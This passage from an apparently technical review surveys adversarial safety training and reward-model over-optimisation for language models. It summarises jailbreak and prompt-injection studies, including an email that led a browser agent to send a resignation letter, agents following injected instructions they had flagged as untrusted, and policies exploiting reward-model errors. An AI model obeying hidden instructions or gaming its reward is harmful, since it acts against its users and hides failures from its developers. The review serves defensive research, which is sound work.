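GCG disrupted TARS's reasoning more often, but TARS was still safer overall. Including the disrupted responses, about 90 per cent of its answers were safe under GCG, against 82 per cent for imitation. This result depends partly on the grading. Under GCG, the model sometimes wrote a harmful answer where its reasoning should have been and then gave a safe one. Kim and colleagues counted such responses as safe because they graded only the text after the reasoning, but a user who could read the reasoning would still have received the harmful text.

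*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2025) also uses reinforcement learning on a model's own mistakes. It trains the model to notice when it has begun to write something unsafe, signal how many tokens to delete and continue from there. The model first learns this from supervised examples, made by inserting violations into otherwise safe text, and then practises on violations it produces itself during reinforcement learning. The abstract describes this second stage as crucial for resisting sophisticated attacks, but gives no figures for how much each stage contributes.

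### Reasoning before the answer

TARS did better than reinforcement learning without reasoning. The comparison comes close to an ablation of reasoning itself, since the prompts, rewards and algorithm were the same. Liu and colleagues found a smaller and less consistent effect in self-play. Reasoning lowered the attack success rate against the Qwen2.5-14B defender from 8.2 to 4.0 per cent on DAN and from 30.8 to 27.2 per cent on WildJailbreak, but raised it slightly on attacked HarmBench and WildGuardTest prompts.

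On Llama 3.1-8B, the main effect was on over-refusal. Without reasoning, the defender answered 52.8 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, compared with 93.6 per cent for the full method. But the full method also includes the everyday examples, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

Kim and colleagues offer two further observations to explain why reasoning helps. TARS wrote about 290 tokens of reasoning on requests for hate speech and about 457 on requests for advice that calls for a qualified professional. They interpret this difference as the model spending more effort on harder cases. They also found that TARS's internal representations separated attack prompts from harmless but suspicious ones more clearly than those of the other versions. Both findings fit the idea that the model judges each request on its merits, but neither comes from an experiment that changed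 the length of the reasoning or the separation and then measured safety.

### Refusals learned by rote

A defender can also learn to give nearly the same refusal to everything it recognises as harmful. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from two chat models to 1,000 harmful and 1,000 ordinary instructions. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1 per cent of responses to ordinary instructions but more than 20 per cent of those to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful instructions began with the same few words.

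The researchers then trained models to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence unrelated to safety, or a response written for each prompt. The models learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps and also produced them on held-out harmful prompts. This makes counting refusals a questionable way to measure transfer, because how easily a model carries a stock sentence over to new prompts has little to do with whether the sentence is a refusal.

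Safety learned this way may also be easy to lose. Zhang and colleagues trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. They paired the harmful instructions with either fixed refusals or "natural" responses that explained why the request was harmful. They then trained the models on 10,000 more ordinary instructions, with no safety examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses to AdvBench, which wasn't in the training data.

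| Model | Responses used in safety training | After safety training | After further ordinary training | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusals | 49.3 | 74.8 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural responses | 28.8 | 58.7 | 29.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed refusals | 23.9 | 86.5 | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Natural responses | 10.5 | 70.1 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed refusals | 41.9 | 79.8 | 38.0 |
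| Llama-3-8B | Natural responses | 35.1 | 60.6 | 25.5 |

Natural responses made the models safer on requests from a new source, both before and after further training on harmless material. The evidence that they helped the models keep this safety during the further training is weaker. The Llama model lost clearly less of it with natural responses, but the Mistral model lost about as much either way and the Qwen model lost slightly more. After the further training, every model gave harmful responses to more than half of the requests.

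The size of the benefit from natural refusals depends on how harmfulness is judged. For the Llama model, the safety classifier Llama Guard flagged 44.6 per cent of responses after training on fixed refusals and 35.6 per cent after training on natural ones. Responses with usable harmful detail made up 23.5 and 20.8 per cent, a difference of about 14 prompts out of 520.

Zhang and colleagues think natural responses work better because they are closer to what the model would write anyway and because they depend on the meaning of the request. They measured this closeness by perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. Lower perplexity tended to go with longer-lasting safety, but the correlation across all their experiments was only 0.28, and the researchers warn against treating perplexity as a cause. Natural responses are also longer and more varied than fixed refusals, and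 the experiments don't separate the effects of these differences.

The study used supervised training and DPO rather than co-training, and AdvBench's requests are not disguised. Its results give developers a reason to reward explanations and useful alternatives over stock refusals, but no one has tested whether this would help a co-trained defender against new attack methods.

### Learning from one example

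Perhaps a system needs only a few examples of a new attack if it can generate more like them. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six attack strategies. They gave a defence one or a few successful examples of each strategy, then had a language model write about 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. They tested the defence on the same strategies and on altered versions, such as the same trick with a different code or language.

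Given one example of each strategy, the best defence reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by 99.6 per cent on the original strategies and 93.6 per cent on the altered ones. The average ASR over both tests was 12 per cent without model-written imitations of the examples and about 1.3 per cent with the full number of them. Using a more capable model to write the imitations also helped, though less consistently. Another defence, which filtered prompts by matching patterns of text, did well on the original strategies but much worse on the altered ones, so the same examples can produce wide or narrow transfer depending on the defence trained on them.

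These results are weaker evidence about defenders than they may seem. The best defence was a separate classifier trained to block suspicious prompts before they reached the chat model, which was unchanged. The altered attacks were variations on the six strategies the classifier had trained on. Testing transfer to a new strategy would have required leaving one of the six out of training. The over-refusal test used ordinary requests from WildChat, which also supplied harmless training examples, so the small rise in refusals may understate the rise for harmless requests that look like attacks.

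TriPlay-RL later applied a similar idea to the defender, with an attacker that built on a small set of disguised requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose adding outside jailbreaks in a range of styles to co-training, so that the defender doesn't depend on one attacker's patterns. They haven't tried this yet.

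## What happens when the reward model misjudges the new prompts?

Adding an attacker's prompts to the training data helps only if the reward model scores the answers to them correctly. The reward model is most likely to be wrong on these prompts. It was trained on human comparisons of answers to existing prompts, whereas the attacker is rewarded for finding requests and disguises that the defender can't yet handle. A disguise that hides a request's purpose from the defender may also hide it from the reward model, especially if both are based on similar language models.

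Training also changes the model's answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that strong optimisation pushes a model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data. Surface features that usually accompany good answers, such as an authoritative tone, can then dominate the score.

A reward model can be much more accurate on some harmful requests than on others. Liang and colleagues tested Skywork's widely available reward model on RewardBench, where it has to give the better of two answers the higher score. It was right 99 per cent of the time on two sets of dangerous and offensive requests, but only 78.7 per cent of the time on DoNotAnswer, a set of more complex harmful requests.

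*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) gives an example of a reward model scoring harmful answers far above a refusal on a familiar topic. A user asked how to attack a financial institution's computers and profit from the panic. The preference data contained two answers, both harmful, and the reward model gave the preferred one 3.28 and the other 2.08. It gave a refusal with scrambled capital letters −1.21. Comparing two harmful answers still yields a "preferred" one, but it teaches the reward model nothing about how either compares with a refusal.

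### Four missed answers in a hundred

Suppose a defender gives 100 answers to newly found prompts. Of these, 60 are safe, 36 are harmful and score low, and 4 are harmful but score as high as the safe ones. The true failure rate is 40 per cent, but the rate calculated from the reward model's scores is 36 per cent.

Now suppose training removes every harmful answer that the reward model caught and leaves the others in their original proportions. Four of every 64 remaining answers are harmful. The defender is much safer, but missed harmful answers now make up 6.25 per cent of its answers, up from 4 per cent. The reward model flags nothing, so a developer who relied on its scores would conclude that the problem was solved. Further training on the same scores would not favour the safe answers over the missed ones.

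The mistake would affect training more directly in MART, which trains the defender on its own high-scoring answers. The four missed answers would enter the training data as good examples.

### When a higher score means a worse defender

The damage is greater if the reward model scores the missed answers above the safe ones. Suppose the safe answers score 0.8, the missed ones 0.9 and the caught ones 0. The exact solution described earlier, which multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, gives the best possible defender for each strength of the KL penalty:

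| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Average reward | Answers flagged as harmful | Answers actually harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.52 | 36% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 20% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 1% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | under 0.1% | 15% |
| 0.05 | 0.83 | under 0.1% | 33% |
| 0.02 | 0.89 | under 0.1% | 91% |

Weakening the penalty helps at first because the defender stops giving the harmful answers that the reward model catches. After that, the defender can raise its score only by replacing safe answers with harmful ones that the reward model overrates. The average reward rises in every row, even though the defender ends up far more dangerous than it was at the start.

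This is over-optimisation, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023, first released in 2022). Human judgements were too expensive to collect at scale, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained proxy reward models on its choices, then optimised answers against those proxies. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, developers see the same pattern in ordinary training, where the run looks healthy but results on other evaluations peak and then decline.

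In the reinforcement-learning experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the KL penalty raised the proxy score that a model could reach at a given distance from its starting point, but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. The penalty can keep a defender from moving too far, much as stopping early would, but it doesn't seem to produce better answers at the same distance.

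How far is too far depends on how much preference data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the true gain in a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread in quality between answers, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence from the starting model, and $M$ is the number of comparisons. $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are candidates for a given prompt, and represents how much comparisons made for other prompts reveal about this one. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

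With 300,000 comparisons, the largest possible gain is about $4.2\sigma$ if $p$ is 1 per cent and $2.0\sigma$ if $p$ is one in 100,000. The limit on useful divergence is 8.7 in the first case and 1.9 in the second. An unfamiliar attack presumably resembles the second case, so a defender could over-optimise on new attacks while still improving on ordinary prompts. This is an extrapolation, because the theorem uses the same $p$ for every prompt.

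Aouad and colleagues tested how the achievable gain grows with the amount of data. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold score that each proxy could deliver on 128 new prompts. This peak grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the gain is simply proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases it by only 40 per cent. A curve in $\log M$ without the square root fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

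The experiments selected or reweighted ready-made answers without reinforcement learning, and the test prompts came from the same general mixture as the training prompts. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an actual training run in legal reasoning. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed close to zero. But that proxy scored surface features, so the run is an extreme case. A safety reward model that catches 36 harmful answers in 40 would do much better, at least at first.

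### Why a small average error isn't enough

One might expect a sufficiently accurate reward model to avoid all this. Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that accuracy on the training data doesn't guarantee it. They measure a reward model's average error as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,y)-R(s,y)|}{\operatorname{range} R}\right]$$

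where $D$ is the distribution of prompts $s$ and answers $y$ in the training data, $R$ is the true reward and $\hat R$ is the learned one. They then ask whether an average error of at most $\epsilon$ guarantees a good policy after optimisation. A policy is good if its regret is below some limit $L$. Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible one, on a scale from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst.

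Their first result is that a small enough $\epsilon$ guarantees low regret if the data gives every possible answer to every prompt some probability. But the largest safe error is proportional to the probability of the *rarest* combination of prompt and answer, and they prove that this limit can't be loosened by more than a factor of about 1.4. Language allows so many combinations that the required accuracy is unachievable.

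For any fixed limit $\epsilon$ on the reward model's average error, the guarantee fails if some bad policy uses only answers whose combined probability in the data is below $\epsilon$. Fluri and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gives harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. Suppose such answers make up one in 100,000 of the training examples, and $\epsilon$ is 0.001. A reward model could give all of them the best possible score instead of the worst and add only 0.00001 to its average error. If it scored them even slightly above the safe answers, the optimal policy would always answer in that style.

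More data of the same kind doesn't help, because these answers stay just as rare. Changing the mixture helps with one style at a time. If there are more than 1,000 non-overlapping harmful styles, at least one must have a probability below 0.001 in any dataset, so no dataset is safe at this level of accuracy.

A KL penalty doesn't restore the guarantee either. Suppose the starting model gives an answer once in a million tries. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that answer grows to about half of all answers if the reward model scores it 1.4 points above the rest, which is possible because Bradley-Terry scores have no upper limit. A classifier's score between 0 and 1 could raise the same answer to about 2 per cent at most. That protection weakens in systems such as GPO, where the penalty covers only the change since the previous round. After two rounds on the same prompt, the answer could exceed 99 per cent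 in the worst case, where every other answer scores 0.

The proofs show that a harmful reward model with a small average error can exist, but they don't show that ordinary training would produce one. Fluri and colleagues say that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and they call their results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. For adversarial training, the proofs suggest that developers should add newly found failures to the reward model's data as well as the defender's.

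### Repairing the reward model first

ARES, which Liang and colleagues developed at Amazon and published in April 2026, does this. Its attacker, an 8-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed, builds each prompt from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. It also writes a harmful answer and a safe one. The defender answers the prompt, and a language-model judge rates the result from 0 for a full refusal to 5 for extreme harm. Meanwhile, the reward model scores the attacker's two answers. These tests separate three types of failure:

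| Type | Defender's answer | Reward model | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe | Overrates a harmful answer | Reward model |
| B | Harmful | Gives the harmful answer a low score | Defender |
| C | Harmful | Gives the harmful answer a high score | Both |

In the earlier example, the 36 caught answers are type B and the four missed ones are type C. Type A failures would not appear among those 100 answers, because the defender doesn't yet write the text that the reward model overrates. These failures still matter because training could teach the defender to write such text.

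After 500 rounds of uniform sampling, the search begins to favour the components of successful prompts, most strongly when the answer was both very harmful and highly rewarded. This directs it towards type C. On the original system, 63.5 per cent of attempts exposed a failure, and the researchers collected 4,000 of them.

The reward model was repaired first, by training it on comparisons from type A and C failures, in which the safe answer should win, mixed with HelpSteer2, a general helpfulness dataset, and FalseReject, which teaches models not to refuse harmless requests. The defender then trained by reinforcement learning on prompts from type B and C failures, again mixed with the two general datasets, using scores from the repaired reward model. If the defender had trained first, it would have learned from the reward model's mistakes that the search had uncovered.

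The repair improved the reward model on prompts from outside ARES. Its accuracy on DoNotAnswer rose from 78.7 to 94.8 per cent, and its average over RewardBench's safety sets rose from 93.2 to 97.6 per cent. But its accuracy fell slightly, from 95.2 to 93.4 per cent, on the part of the test with harmless requests that should be answered.

### How much safer the defender became

The defender was Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that Liang and colleagues first tuned for helpfulness. They compared ARES with a version that went through the same two repairs using 10,800 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a general safety dataset. The table's first four rows give the share of answers judged safe, and the fifth gives the share of harmless requests the defender refused.

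| Test | Before safety training | General safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARES's red-team set | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| HarmBench | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Wrong refusals on XSTest | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

ARES's lead is largest on its own red-team set. Liang and colleagues don't describe how they built that set, but if its prompts came from the attacker used in training, they would closely resemble the training prompts, and the jump from 0.67 to 0.96 would exaggerate the general benefit. The public tests are better evidence of transfer. Compared with training on general safety data, ARES more than halved the failures on HarmBench, from 12 to 5 per cent, and roughly halved them on StrongREJECT. It also did better on PKU-SafeRLHF's test prompts than the defender trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's data.

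The scoring favours refusals. An answer counts as safe only if the judge scores it 0, which requires a complete refusal. An answer that declined the harmful part and offered a cautious alternative might score 1 and count as a failure. Wrong refusals rose only slightly on XSTest, but the evaluation included no harmless requests disguised in the same ways as the harmful ones.

To compare ARES's attacks with those of three other search methods, Liang and colleagues repaired only the defender and left the original reward model in place. With ARES's prompts, that defender responded safely to 86% of HarmBench's requests, compared with 95% for the full method, which repairs both models. This gap overstates the effect of repairing the reward model, because the defender-only version apparently used 3,000 prompts and the full method used 4,000. With both repairs and only 2,000 examples, however, the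 defender still reached 91%. Repairing the reward model therefore seems to help even with less data, though with 320 test prompts a gap between 86% and 91% would arise by chance about one time in 20.

The choice of attacks mattered about as much. When the search sampled its components uniformly instead of adaptively, repairing both models gave a score of only 0.88 on HarmBench.

FalseReject, the data against over-refusal, was also essential. Without it, the defender wrongly refused 19% of XSTest's harmless requests instead of 10%, while its safety rate on StrongREJECT rose only from 97% to 99%. Repairing a reward model with harmful examples alone would therefore bring back the problem of the defender earning reward by refusing too much.

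### The second search

When Liang and colleagues searched for failures again after the repairs, the success rate had fallen from 63.5 per cent to 4.3 per cent. They say the remaining failures often involved complex reasoning or ambiguous requests, and that removing those failures would probably cause more over-refusal.

Liang and colleagues don't mention a new prompt generator for this search, so it probably used the same attacker and the same lists of topics, personas, goals and tactics. If so, the repaired system had already trained on thousands of prompts from this source. The result shows that ARES fixed most of the failures its own attacker could find, including those from new combinations of familiar components, but it doesn't show how many a different attacker would find. They also trained a defender using a second attacker, built from a Ministral model, so they could have run a stronger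 check by testing each defender against the other's attacker, although both attackers used the same lists.

The fall is also hard to interpret because the published rates aren't broken down by type of failure. When a search counts type A failures, its failure rate can fall because the reward model has become more accurate, even if the defender's behaviour hasn't changed. HarmBench gives a clearer measure of the defender's safety on prompts from elsewhere. The defender still failed on 5 per cent of requests there.

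### Hardening the reward model alone

Two other methods improve the reward model by searching for answers it misjudges, rather than for new prompts, and adding corrected comparisons to its training data. They then test the policies trained against it.

The first is Adv-RM, from NVIDIA and Georgia Tech. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a language model to write answers that one reward model likes and another dislikes:

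$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$R_1$ is the reward model under attack, $R_2$ is the second one, and $T(x)$ is the average score of ordinary answers to prompt $x$. The constant $C$ ensures that the second case is always worth less than the first. The researchers set $\lambda$ to at least 8, so a low score from the second model counts heavily.

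The method found mistakes in leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. Human judges agreed that 79 to 100 per cent of the attacks had caused scoring mistakes. Bukharin and colleagues then paired about 1,000 such answers with better ordinary ones, added the pairs to the preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked.

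Policies trained against the hardened reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual, but their best performance was only slightly higher. The method therefore gives developers more room for error when they can't tell exactly when quality has peaked, but adds little if they already stop training at the right moment. It also takes about three times as much computing as ordinary human-feedback training. These experiments concerned general helpfulness, and the reward model's safety score on RewardBench fell slightly, from 85.4 to 85.1 per cent.

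Pathmanathan and Huang's method, REFORM, uses the reward model to find its own errors. A language model trained to give acceptable answers writes a response one token at a time. At each step, the reward model steers it towards whichever of the five most likely tokens would lower the score. This produces acceptable answers that the reward model scores too low. A second language model, trained on reversed preferences, produces bad answers that the reward model scores too high. The researchers keep the answers whose scores reverse the correct ranking and retrain the reward model on them.

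Pathmanathan and Huang applied this to the 5 per cent of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently. The dataset grew by about 10 per cent, which would fit each chosen pair yielding two new comparisons. The new reward model held up better, on average, when they made answers wordier, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words, but did slightly worse when they changed the capitalisation. Its accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 on another, differences of about three and nine pairs in 512. Training the new model from scratch was important, because when they instead fine-tuned the old one on the new pairs alone, its accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.5 per cent, hardly better than guessing.

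REFORM's experiments measured harmfulness directly, unlike Adv-RM's. Policies trained with the new reward model, by PPO or DPO, gave answers that a Gemini model rated as equally harmful or slightly less so. The same was true when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers. Pathmanathan and Huang present these results only as graphs and describe the improvement as slight. They credit it to the reward model relying less on misleading surface features. The gain may be small because a policy that stays close to its starting model seldom writes the odd answers that the repair covers. Adv-RM's results would fit this explanation, since its benefit appeared mainly in long training runs, where policies had time to drift towards such answers.

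Adv-RM and REFORM did not test their policies against new attack prompts, so ARES provides the only direct evidence here that repairing a reward model makes a defender safer on them. All three methods rely on another source of judgement to expose the reward model's mistakes. ARES uses a judge, Adv-RM uses a second reward model, and REFORM assumes that its two language models reliably write good and bad answers. If that other source makes the same mistake as the reward model, the search misses it.

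A simple way to look for such mistakes is to have people read some of the answers that passed. In the example, four of the 64 passing answers were harmful, so someone who read 20 of the 64 at random would have about a 79 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four.

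## Does the improvement last against attackers who respond to it?

ARES's second search found few new failures, but it probably used the same attacker that supplied the training prompts. Someone who wants to misuse a released model can change methods and keep searching, so the attack success rate on a fixed test set overstates how safe the model is in practice.

A test set measures the average failure rate over its prompts, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works. Suppose a defender used to fail on 20 per cent of an attacker's rewrites of a request and now fails on 2 per cent. The ASR falls by 90 per cent, and the average number of tries needed rises from 5 to 50. But if the rewrites are independent, an attacker who makes 100 tries will still succeed about 87 per cent of the time. Test prompts taken from attacks on older models, like the attacked HarmBench set, can also overstate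 the improvement, because training may stop those particular prompts from working without removing the weakness behind them.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Their attack success rate was above 90 per cent for most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

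### Timing the search for a new failure

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to measure this by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The system it studied was meant to continue short stories without injuring any characters. A language model proposed the next sentence, and a classifier blocked proposals that seemed to introduce an injury. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through. Contractors provided the training signal by labelling each passage as injurious or not, so there were no reward-model errors.

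The researchers attacked the classifier in three rounds. Contractors first wrote injurious passages that it missed, then GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and finally contractors rewrote passages with a tool that suggested wording changes. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the passages collected so far. Nearly 19,000 of the final classifier's 166,210 training passages came from attacks. The table shows the average time a contractor took to find one failure, with 95 per cent intervals.

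| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

Training roughly doubled the time it took to break the classifier, both with and without the tool. But the tool cancelled most of that gain. A contractor with the tool could break the trained classifier in 26 minutes, not much longer than the 20 minutes it took to break the untrained classifier without it.

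An ordinary test would not have revealed any of this. On about 100,000 new passages, the first and last classifiers each let through only 2 of the 2,447 that described injuries, yet people could find a failure in one of the classifiers in 13 minutes.

The failures that remained after training also seemed milder, although this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier. When Ziegler and colleagues themselves attacked the classifiers, they found more blatant injuries than the contractors had, partly because they searched differently.

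### Gemini and hidden instructions

Most of the recent evidence from developers concerns AI agents, which read emails and web pages and act on a user's behalf. The threat is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. The user's own request is harmless, so the agent should complete it and ignore the hidden instructions rather than refuse.

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how the company trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore injected instructions. The researchers used automated attacks to generate many thousands of successful injections. They then obtained safe responses by adding a warning to the prompt, and used a classifier to keep only those that carried out the user's request and ignored the injection. Gemini learned to imitate these responses, much as MART's defender trained on its own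 best answers. The researchers also trained Gemini on the attacks with reinforcement learning.

The first test used 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against the previous model, Gemini 2.0. They involved five tools that were absent from the adversarial training. The attack success rate was 92 per cent on Gemini 2.0 and 18 per cent on Gemini 2.5, which looks like good transfer to new tools.

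The researchers then ran three attack programs against Gemini 2.5 itself to find injections that would make it leak a passport number through an email tool, which was in the adversarial training, or a calendar tool, which wasn't. The figures are the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, of the best injection each program found, measured on conversations the program hadn't used in its search.

| Attack program | Email: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
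|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 → 53.6 | 100 → 94.6 |
| Actor Critic | 66.2 → 40.8 | 96.8 → 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 → 4.2 | 98.6 → 0 |

The researchers report an average reduction of about 47 per cent. They probably mean percentage points, because the average ASR in the table falls from 89 to 42 per cent, which is a relative reduction of 53 per cent. They add that without these tests they would have overestimated how robust Gemini 2.5 is.

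Comparing 18 with 94.6 per cent exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of test, because the first figure is an average over many injections and the second is for the single best one. But an attacker would use the best one, and it worked in almost every conversation.

Training helped most against Beam Search, which produces strings of random-looking text, and least against TAP, which writes ordinary language. MART's results with GCG showed the same pattern. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 is also more capable than Gemini 2.0, which the researchers think made natural-language attacks harder to resist. The same three programs also supplied the training attacks, so the tests don't show how Gemini would respond to a new kind of attack.

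A failed adaptive attack doesn't prove that a model is safe. The researchers had earlier tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, with three attacks on each. In 8 of the 24 comparisons, searching against the defended model worked less well than reusing injections found on the undefended one. They suspect that a defence can deprive the search of useful feedback while leaving the weakness in place. Beam Search's score of zero on the calendar task may therefore reflect the limits of Beam Search more than Gemini's robustness, and a careful tester would also try injections found on the undefended model.

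### Checking each action against the user's request

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, first measured how much the apparent success of existing defences depends on testing them with fixed attacks. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the most successful fixed attack on each defence had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 21.7 per cent, compared with 41.8 per cent for the most successful adaptive attack. Some of this gap comes from the choice of cases, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that they had selected for being vulnerable.

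Their own defence, RETA, trains an agent to reason before each action about whether the action follows from what the user asked. An attacker can reword an injection in endless ways but can't change the user's request. To collect training data, an attacker model searched for injections that worked on a frozen, undefended agent, and earned a bonus for new strategies. The defender then trained on these injections by reinforcement learning, with three main rewards for each completed attempt:

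- 1 if the agent did not carry out the injected task, and 0 if it did.
- 1 if it completed the user's task, and 0 if it didn't.
- A score from 0 to 1 for its reasoning, given by a language-model judge.

Programs determine the first two rewards by checking what happened in the task, so the defender can't earn them with text that merely sounds safe. The second reward also penalises a defender that gives up whenever it sees something suspicious. The reasoning score, which depends on a judge's opinion, carries less weight.

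The researchers trained the agent on tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life, and tested it on tasks involving Slack, banking, office work and travel. They kept five families of fixed attacks out of training and also ran six adaptive attack programs. The table gives percentages. MetaSecAlign is an earlier defence that also works by training the model.

| Model and defence | ASR, unseen fixed attacks | ASR, adaptive attacks | User's task completed under adaptive attack | User's task completed with no attack |
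|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 33.3 | 32.1 | 57.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, MetaSecAlign | 3.5 | 12.5 | 69.2 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, RETA | 2.9 | 2.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 13.5 | 14.2 | 47.1 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MetaSecAlign | 2.7 | 5.0 | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RETA | 1.8 | 3.8 | 49.2 | 45.4 |

On Qwen, RETA and MetaSecAlign look almost the same under fixed attacks, but RETA has a lower attack success rate under adaptive attacks. MetaSecAlign's agent, however, completed the user's task more often under adaptive attack. On Llama, 9 of 240 adaptive attacks succeeded against RETA and 12 against MetaSecAlign, a difference too small to show which defence is stronger.

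Adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, so each model was tested on only 40 cases. The most successful program broke RETA's Qwen agent in 3 of them, and the 95 per cent interval for that rate runs from about 3 to 20 per cent. Averaging over the six programs understates the danger, since a real attacker could try all of them. The six programs succeeded seven times in total against the Qwen agent, so an attacker using all six would have broken between 3 and 7 of the 40 cases (7.5 to 17.5 per cent).

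All six of RETA's adaptive attackers were automated, and human attackers might do better. Nasr and colleagues compared the two on selected scenarios and defences. An automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while participants in a red-teaming contest collectively succeeded every time.

Nasr and colleagues also argue, from experience with image classifiers, that adversarial training gives meaningful protection only when the attacks are optimised inside the training loop. RETA doesn't quite meet this condition, because its attacker searched against a frozen agent rather than the defender as it improved. The published results don't show whether varied attacks and reasoning partly make up for this, or whether a stronger attacker would find more failures than the tests did.

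In some of the remaining failures, the agent stated in its reasoning that an instruction was untrusted but carried it out anyway. He et al. attribute this to rewards that depend on the outcome of the whole attempt, not on whether each action matches the reasoning before it.

### Automating the repairs

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the same kind of loop in a commercial product, a browser agent that clicks and types for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. Before settling on an attack, the model can try it in a simulator and read a full record of the agent's response. The record includes reasoning that outside users can't see, which gives OpenAI's model an advantage over outside attackers. In one attack the model found, an email in the user's inbox caused the agent to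 send the chief executive a resignation letter when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. By December 2025, it had released one such version to all Atlas users. The attacks also guide changes to monitoring and other safeguards. But the company gives no attack success rates from before or after the training, so its account shows that a developer uses repeated adversarial training but not how much safer the agent became. It also doesn't explain what reward or examples the agent learns from.

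At Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods for ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. For each kind, the agents repeatedly trained a small open model, for about half an hour each time, and tried to raise its scores on three to five benchmarks. They used these scores to decide which methods to pursue.

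The researchers hid one more benchmark per failure from the agents. For all ten failures, the method that did best on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. Methods developed against a single benchmark didn't carry over in this way, which again suggests that it matters to develop against varied benchmarks.

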